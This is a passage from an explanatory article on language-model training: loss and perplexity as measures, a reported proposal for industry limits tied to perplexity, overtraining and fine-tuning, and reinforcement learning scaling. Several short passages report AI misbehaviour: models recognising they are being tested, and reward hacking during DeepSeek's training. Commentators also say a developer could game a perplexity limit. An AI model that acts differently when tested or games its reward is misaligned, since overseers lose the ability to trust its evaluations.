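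Nobody knows the irreducible loss on this text either, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. If it is 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the same fall removed only a third. Pachocki expects reductions in loss to get smaller near the minimum while each one brings a larger jump in intelligence. Gadre and colleagues' formula also gives larger gains in test scores for the same reduction in loss when the loss is lower, but they fitted it to small models on standard tests, far from the abilities Pachocki has in mind.

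A model with a low loss can still give wrong answers. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two options each. One gives the right option a probability of 55% every time, so it gets them all right with a loss of 0.60. The other gives the right option 90% on nine questions and 45% on the tenth. It gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.17 because it was confident on the rest. Lower loss and higher accuracy usually go together across a large and varied text, but a single loss figure can't show the exceptions.

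Comparing the loss of two checkpoints from one run largely avoids the problems with tokenizers and data, as long as the developer didn't change the data mixture partway through. The checkpoints share a tokenizer, a test text and a minimum possible loss. Loss is therefore better suited to comparing a model with an earlier version of itself than to ranking models from different companies.

### A limit on how low the loss may go

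Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would agree not to go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to get less reliable as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce advances in pretraining too quickly for safety research to keep up.

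He did not name a first limit or a date. He expects further powerful abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, and for models at that level he proposes shared rules for testing them and for challenging the developer's argument that they are safe. Reuters, as relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), noted that the proposal also does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

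Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the company's most important publication in some time. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, was less sure perplexity was the right metric but preferred it to compute alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute, and those gains show up in the loss but not in a count of operations.

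Others asked Anthropic to publish its own figures. thezvi supported the request but suggested that securities law might make publication difficult before 14 December, because the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, was much more critical, arguing that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. One way would be to mix a little randomness into its predictions. If a model spread 10% of its probability evenly over all tokens, its loss could rise by as much as 0.105, from 0.76 back to about 0.87, but the token it ranks first would never change. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known test set would be easy, but thought most other measures would be even easier to game.

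Learning-rate decay would also make a limit on loss harder to enforce. Decay lowered the loss by about 0.07 in a model with 1 billion parameters and by 0.13 in one with 8 billion. Both drops are larger than the gap between 0.76 and 0.70, although the losses were measured on different texts. A developer could stop a run just above an agreed limit and keep a snapshot that a short decay would bring below it. An effective rule would therefore have to cover the loss a snapshot could reach after decay as well as its current loss.

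A limit on pretraining would also leave developers free to continue with post-training. Stein-Perlman and Davidmanheim both consider that a serious gap, and the similar losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggest how much post-training could still improve models under such a limit. Stein-Perlman adds that research would continue during a pause, so developers could make rapid progress as soon as it ended. He would rather limit the compute available to developers or require a delay before they deploy new models. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers have agreed on rules.

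## Can a model be trained for too long?

A model can be trained for too long in several senses. The gains from more training can shrink until they no longer justify the cost. A model trained on the same text too many times can memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. Some researchers have also found that a model can keep improving throughout pretraining but perform worse after fine-tuning than an earlier checkpoint would have. Shrinking gains are routine and memorising is easy to detect, but researchers still disagree about how often long pretraining harms the fine-tuned model, and why.

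### When the gains become small

Under the Chinchilla law, more text always lowers the loss a little, but test scores can flatten sooner. In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on up to 320 billion tokens, with every model completing its own schedule. The average score on six tests of science and common sense rose from about 46% after 20 billion tokens to about 52% after 80 billion, or roughly three points per doubling. The next doubling, to 160 billion, added less than one point.

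That slowdown is sharper than the scaling law suggests. With the replication's constants, the loss falls by 0.14 over the first two of those doublings and by 0.05 over the third. If scores had improved in proportion, the third doubling would have added about two points. But the constants come from different text, and a difference of one point could be noise.

Qi and colleagues conclude that models of this kind stop benefiting from more pretraining at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, so larger models can benefit from more tokens. They tested models after a mathematics-heavy middle stage and fine-tuning. Doubling pretraining from 80 billion to 160 billion tokens raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 12.1% to 12.8% for the one-billion-parameter model, and from 11.3% to 22.0% for the four-billion-parameter model. Eighty billion tokens is only 20 per parameter for the larger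 model, so it still had much more to gain.

The limit probably also depends on the training text and the tests. ZGCM-1 was still improving steadily at roughly 140 to 360 tokens per parameter, mostly beyond the point where the EvoLM models levelled off, though its training text shifted towards code and mathematics during training.

### Overfitting and early stopping

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. If it sees the same page many times, it can lower its loss by memorising the exact wording, which is no use on other pages.

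To detect overfitting, developers keep some text out of training and regularly measure the model's loss on it, called the validation loss. At first, the training loss and the validation loss fall together. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise, the model is overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer ends the run once the validation loss has stopped improving for a while and keeps the checkpoint where it was lowest.

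Early stopping matters little when a model sees each text only once, because it then gains nothing from memorising. It matters more when text is repeated, and developers may need to repeat more text in future. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3% while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples.

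### How many times can a model reread the same text?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Some made as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. Repeating the text a few times did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

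They extended the Chinchilla law by replacing the number of training tokens with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and its fitted value is about 15. The table applies the formula.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
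|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 44 | 15.1 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

For up to four passes, repeated text is nearly as good as new text. Over 16 passes, the repeats are worth about 63% as much as new text on average, and the gains fade quickly after that. Under the formula, no number of passes can make the model better than one pass over 16 times as much new text would.

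The lower rows are too optimistic because the formula cannot represent overfitting. In the experiments, the loss of models trained for 44 passes began to rise midway through training, and the formula considerably underestimated their final loss.

Kim and colleagues studied a more extreme case, with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, the validation loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first and then rose as they added passes over the text. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than one with 600 million.

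Much stronger weight decay did help, because it discourages memorising. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. The best value in these experiments was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual strength, for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The steady gains came from larger models and not from endless rereading. The best number of passes was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

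Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43 under this formula. Kim and colleagues got a lower loss by training three 300-million-parameter models on the same text and averaging their predictions. At this scale, a developer who has run out of text would therefore do better to train another model than to keep training the first.

Overfitting is more common in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and several passes over the data are normal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100,000 mathematics examples for between 1 and 32 passes. Its mathematics scores rose until about the eighth pass, but its scores in other subjects peaked after two to four passes and then fell.

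### Can longer pretraining make fine-tuning go worse?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a pretrained model that performs better can be a worse starting point for fine-tuning. They used checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every test they tried until the end of pretraining.

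The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations used to make assistants helpful and harmless. The final checkpoint did worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and by about 2% on school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers chose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged three runs, so a badly chosen rate or one unlucky run is unlikely to explain the decline.

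They call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss was only two or three per cent. The harm also depended on what they taught the model. When they trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, later checkpoints kept getting better at the new task but lost more of their ability on text. On a test about everyday objects, later checkpoints ended up worse than earlier ones.

### Why a better model might be easier to damage

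The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Fine-tuning works by changing the parameters, and the same amount of change destroys more of what a model has learned if it was pretrained for longer.

In the earlier example with a single parameter w, the loss is ½hw² above its minimum, where h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. If pretraining leaves w at the minimum and fine-tuning moves it a distance d, the loss on ordinary text rises by ½hd². If h doubles during pretraining, the same move raises the loss twice as much. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for whole models, with the curvature measured in the direction that fine-tuning moves the parameters.

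More pretraining therefore helps the final model only while it lowers the loss by more than it raises the damage from fine-tuning. Late in a long run, the loss falls so slowly that a very small increase in damage would cancel the gain. The Chinchilla law with the replication's constants predicts a fall of only about 0.006 between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues also analysed a simple network for which they could prove the effect. It learns the features of its data one by one, strongest first. They then add random noise of variance γ² to the parameters. Once the network has learned a feature of strength σ, its loss after the noise changes by about

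(2dγ² − σ) × σ,

where d is the number of dimensions of the data. For a strong feature, σ is larger than 2dγ² and the change is negative, so learning it helps. The later features are weaker, and eventually the network loses more from the added sensitivity than it gains from the feature.

Researchers trained language models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to them. Noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained. With enough noise, the damaged models first got better with more pretraining and then worse, and larger noise made the decline start earlier. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

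A developer can compensate by fine-tuning more gently, but the model may then learn less. When the researchers picked the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, long pretraining eventually made the 30-million-parameter model worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of them. It made the model worse at the new task itself in only two cases. Long pretraining therefore seems more likely to make a model lose older abilities than to stop it learning new ones.

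### Is the cause more tokens or a lower learning rate?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the learning rate had not finished falling at the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. That would normally put the earlier checkpoint at a disadvantage, but it gave the better fine-tuned model. The unfinished learning-rate decay therefore cannot explain the result.

A more serious objection is that lowering the learning rate might itself make a model easier to damage. In the bowl example, one training step moves the parameter from w to (1 − ηh)w, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. A model training at rate η therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above 2/η. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold, so the model can move into much narrower valleys.

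In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) looked for this effect in real models. They studied SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, two open models trained mostly at a constant learning rate. Both models' sensitivity to random noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B also jumped then. They conclude that learning rate decay drives the effect more than the number of tokens does, though they acknowledge that their evidence is a correlation. They also measured how well the models fitted the fine-tuning examples, not how well they did on new examples of the same task.

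The small models from Springer and colleagues complicate this conclusion. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, short or long, yet the models trained for longer were more fragile. Watts and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, found the same in finished runs of a 60-million-parameter model on 12 to 192 billion tokens.

Both findings could be true. If the learning-rate schedule stretches with the run, a longer run spends more steps at low learning rates, which gives the model more time to move into narrow valleys. Someone could test this by decaying the learning rate over the same number of steps in runs of different lengths.

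The strongest evidence that learning-rate decay matters is that models trained without it scored slightly better after fine-tuning. The gap was wider when *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* added a mid-training stage. The eight-billion-parameter model whose learning rate decayed only during mid-training had the best test scores before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored 2.5 points lower than the model trained with no decay. These experiments compare learning-rate schedules, not lengths of training, so they don't show what extra tokens do on their own.

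### Finished runs and earlier checkpoints

EvoLM tests larger, finished models. The next table shows its results for one-billion-parameter models after the mathematics-heavy middle stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The other subjects are code, logic, reading tables and common sense, and all figures are percentages.

| Pretraining tokens | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, pass@16 | Other subjects, one answer | Other subjects, majority of 16 answers | Other subjects, pass@16 |
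|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 18.0 | 45.4 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 17.5 | 45.1 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 20.1 | 49.0 | 28.3 | 29.9 | 62.6 |

When pretraining increased from 160 to 320 billion tokens, scores fell by about two points on two of the measures for subjects other than mathematics. Every model completed its schedule, so missing decay cannot explain the drop. Qi and colleagues consider the drop consistent with the findings of Springer and colleagues, but the support is weak because each row describes a single model and the score for one answer did not fall. The model with the most pretraining was the best at mathematics, the subject of the later training. This fits the idea that long pretraining mainly puts older abilities at risk.

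An earlier study of OLMo-1B seems to suggest the opposite. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) also fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the model's pretraining, and concluded that more pretraining brings improvements that appear only after fine-tuning. On some tasks, including writing summaries and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the pretrained model made no visible progress throughout pretraining, even with four worked examples in the prompt.

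The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sun and Dredze spaced their checkpoints evenly over the whole run, so their results show the overall trend, while Springer and colleagues report a decline only in the last part. A model can gain from most of its pretraining and lose a little at the end. The studies also used different fine-tuning data, with Sun and Dredze mostly training the model on one narrow task at a time.

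Their results also suggest that the choice of fine-tuning task matters far more than the length of pretraining. Models fine-tuned to sort text into categories did 61% worse, on average, at writing text than models without fine-tuning, while models fine-tuned to write text lost almost none of their ability to sort it. This pattern held at every stage of pretraining. The losses in writing were far larger than the two or three per cent difference in the OLMo-1B comparison.

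Other experiments partly support the idea that models become more fragile with longer pretraining. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how easily a small disturbance during fine-tuning sends a model to a different solution, and reports that longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to such disturbances. One of the two groups of models had gone through its pretraining text about 100 times, so overfitting may have contributed to the result in that group.

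### What developers can do about it

The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with one billion parameters until they fitted the new examples equally well. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, so the researchers recommend the lowest rate that still teaches the new task properly.

Another way to reduce the harm is to change the training text less abruptly. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo-1B checkpoints, but moved gradually from pretraining text to fine-tuning examples. The later checkpoints suffered less damage, and the models still learned the new task well. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also worked. The harm therefore depends on both how long developers pretrain a model and how they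 fine-tune it.

Developers can also make the pretrained model itself less fragile. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, in which each training step has two parts. The first moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second calculates the correction at that worse point and applies it to the original parameters. This steers the model towards parameter values where the loss stays low even if they shift.

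The method cut the damage from fine-tuning on code by 80% in a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. It roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, but the researchers kept much of the benefit by using it only while the learning rate decayed, which added about 10% to the computation. They then tried it on OLMo-2-1B, a newer model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, during a further 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Before fine-tuning, the model scored slightly lower than one given ordinary mid-training (42.9% versus 43.2%), but it lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They report no such benefit after fine-tuning on texts about music.

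Shortening the learning rate decay also helped. In the 60-million-parameter model, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best results at the end of pretraining, but lowering it over only the last 5% gave the best trade-off between learning code and keeping general ability during fine-tuning. Raising the peak learning rate had a similar effect, and again the best setting for pretraining was not the best for fine-tuning.

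A developer who has saved checkpoints can apply early stopping to pretraining and fine-tuning together, by fine-tuning several late pretraining checkpoints in the same way and keeping the one with the best result. This takes far less compute than another pretraining run. If the last stretch of pretraining made the model worse, the developer has wasted the compute used for that stretch but can still use the better model from an earlier checkpoint.

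### Does this affect the largest models?

The largest models in these experiments have eight billion parameters, and most are far smaller, so they provide little direct evidence about frontier models. The amount of training relative to size may matter more than size itself. OLMo-1B's results began to decline after roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter. The largest K2-Horizon model received about 40 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining stage, or 640 counting only the parameters active for each token. If the decline depends on that ratio, such a model is still well short of the point where OLMo-1B's results began to worsen.

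The ratio of training tokens to parameters is only a rough guide, because the turning point in the small models also depended on the fine-tuning task and the learning rate. By this measure, the models most at risk are small and heavily overtrained, such as the seven-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, which was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter.

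## How much does longer reinforcement learning add?

Longer reinforcement learning usually raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, until the gains level off. In the largest run to which researchers have fitted a curve, stopping halfway would have kept over 90% of the improvement. Researchers agree less about whether the extra training gives a model new ways to solve problems or only makes it use the ones it already has more reliably.

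### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning is easiest to study on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that must pass a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a widely copied method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step has four parts.

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program scores every answer, mainly on whether the final result is correct.
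3. For each question, the computer takes the score of each answer, subtracts the average of all 16, and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of the change keeps one lucky batch from altering the model too much.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

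If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Easy questions therefore stop being useful as the model improves, and very hard ones may never become useful. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a correct answer.

### The S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that would do for reinforcement learning what the Chinchilla law does for pretraining. They settled on

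R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R(C) is the model's average pass rate after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The test uses 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and the model attempts each one 16 times. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches if training continues indefinitely. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

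The table shows how a hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% progresses when B = 1. The last column instead gives the share of the gain when B = 1.92, the value Khatri and colleagues fitted to their standard run.

| Compute used | Pass rate, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of C_mid | 23.6% | 9% | 1% |
| Half of C_mid | 33.3% | 33% | 21% |
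| C_mid | 40.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice C_mid | 46.7% | 67% | 79% |
| Ten times C_mid | 56.4% | 91% | 99% |

With B = 1, stopping training at half of C_mid leaves the pass rate 6.7 points below its value at C_mid and 26.7 points below the ceiling. Stopping at a tenth of C_mid widens those gaps to 16.4 and 36.4 points.

The top rows of the last column are less reliable. C_mid was about 2,500 GPU-hours in the standard run, and the researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits. The pass rate rises quickly in that period, almost in a straight line, and only later follows the S-shaped curve. The law is therefore a better guide to the effect of stopping a long run early than of stopping soon after the start.

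### How well early results predict later ones

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. Khatri and colleagues fitted the law to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run closely followed the prediction. They also trained Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, and accurately predicted its pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

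A power law, like the ones used for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the same first half of the longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped law predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. When the researchers repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 1.5 points in either direction.

For the longest run, C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours and B was 1.70. With those constants, the model had made 46% of its possible gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, 93% after 50,000 and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run added less than 5% of the possible gain, which is at most three percentage points. A pause in reinforcement learning would delay much more progress early in such a run than late.

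The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, although the model then learned more slowly at first. A model that has stopped improving may therefore improve again if its developers change the recipe. The larger model, Scout, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the smaller one with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

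Some recipes also break down if they run for too long. The researchers' version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. In other runs where 10–15% of answers were cut off, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself.

### The straight-line law

Several 2026 papers use a simpler law, in which the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

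R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref).

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the slope. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Meta reported gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model, and two academic groups used the same formula.

The two laws are hard to tell apart in the middle of a run. Under the S-shaped law with B = 1, going from half of C_mid to C_mid adds 17% of the possible gain, and the next doubling adds another 17%. But going from four to eight times C_mid adds only 9%. The straight line doesn't reflect this slowdown, and would predict scores above 100% if extended far enough.

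Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. Over the remaining steps, the mathematics model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on both levelled off and followed the S-shaped curve on most of the tests.

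Average and mathematics scores were predictable up to about twice the compute used in the fit. Coding and planning scores were less predictable, even within that range. The experiment did not go beyond twice the compute, so it does not show that the laws fail there. Khatri and colleagues predicted Scout's results over a 2.8-fold increase in compute, but they tested on problems from the same collection as the training data, which is an easier test.

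Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws work. In their mathematical model, training shifts probability towards strategies that lead to correct answers, and both laws approximate that shift over a limited range. A good fit to the first part of a run is therefore weak evidence for either law and a poor basis for predicting the result of ten times as much training.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero over 10,400 steps

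The best-known long run with published details produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours, and the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

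On AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek also tracked the model's progress on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty.

| MATH problems | Early in the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | Soon reached 90–95% | 90–95% |
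| Level 4 | About 78% | About 95% |
| Level 5 | About 55% | About 90% |

The later training mattered mainly for problems the model could not yet solve reliably, so someone who tested it only on the easier problems would have concluded that most of the run was wasted.

The model's answers also got longer, and by the end of training it used words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" five to seven times as often as at the start. It hardly ever wrote "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000, often when going back over its reasoning.

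Late in the run, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Some of the final score therefore comes from letting the model reason at greater length, not just from training it for longer. The model began using "wait" more often at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to that too.

The model may also have memorised test questions, because its pretraining text ran to July 2024, several months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but could not rule out reworded copies. However, the model scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after the text was collected, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its ability.

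### One model before and after further reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore built a more usable model, DeepSeek-R1, and published the model's scores before and after each of its two stages of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand demonstrations and then trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, including many correct answers written by the model from the first stage. The second stage of reinforcement learning took another 1,700 steps and also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report. All are percentages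 except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

| Test | Before stage one | After stage one | Before stage two | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
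| Arena-Hard (quality of general answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage added 15 points on AIME, and the second added less than two. Guo and colleagues explain that most of the model's reasoning training came before the second stage. The second stage mainly improved general answers, which the first stage had not rewarded, but the Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points, more than in the first stage.

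DeepSeek used rewards for general answers only in the last 400 steps. Another model judged these answers instead of a fixed rule, and training on its rewards for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. Longer reinforcement learning therefore helps only while the reward remains a good measure of quality.

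### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, so the model solves more problems in one attempt without widening the range of problems it can solve. Trained models did better than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many.

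A made-up example shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has 50 easier problems, which the base model solves in 40% of attempts, and 50 harder ones, which it solves in 1%. After training, the model mostly uses methods that work on the easier problems and rarely tries those that the harder ones need, so its success rate rises to 90% on the easier problems but falls to 0.1% on the harder ones. Pass@1 more than doubles, from 20.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

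In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues gave a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter model between 0 and 32 passes of reinforcement learning over the same 100,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy with a single answer peaked at about 8 to 16 passes and then levelled off. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell considerably after only four passes. Among those solved problems, the share of correct attempts kept rising. The researchers concluded that the later training mainly made the model more confident in answers it could already produce.

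However, the later fall in pass@16 followed a rise during reinforcement learning. On mathematics, pass@16 was 34.5% before reinforcement learning and still 45.1% after eight passes. This increase does not prove that the model learned new methods, since 16 attempts are too few to find solutions that the original model produced only rarely.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked for such rare solutions directly. It examined 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before a short period of reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. However, the study also found signs that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

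### Evidence from longer training and harder problems

The best-known evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities is ProRL, a 2025 study. According to Khatri and colleagues, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They took several measures to keep the model from settling on a narrow range of answers, and reported that it learned solution strategies the base model did not have.

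Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in their models. In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training problems reversed the direction of the change on a set of programming problems. Large gains in the number of solvable problems generally came where the base model had solved few.

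They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training on mathematics. On 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's answers to the same question. For example, in all 16 of its answers to one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

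Neither result shows that training created a method the base model could never have used. The base model might have used binary search given a thousand attempts. Pass@1024 has the same limitation. A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it will almost certainly solve the problem, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing the probabilities of existing strategies can raise or lower the number of problems solved.

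Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Xumeng Wen and others in which checking the reasoning as well as the final answer could change which model scored higher. A fall in pass@1024 on such tests may therefore be partly due to the trained model making fewer lucky guesses.

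Developers can also add new methods deliberately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. It then gave the model a teacher's guidance on those problems and used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the teacher supplied some of the methods, this does not show that a model would discover them by practising for longer without a teacher.

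There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already produce, and this seems to explain most of the gain from short runs. The evidence that it teaches new methods is weaker, because a limited number of attempts by the base model cannot prove that it lacked them. Still, raising a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 can make the model worth trying on a problem that nobody would have used it for.

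### Which results apply to frontier models?

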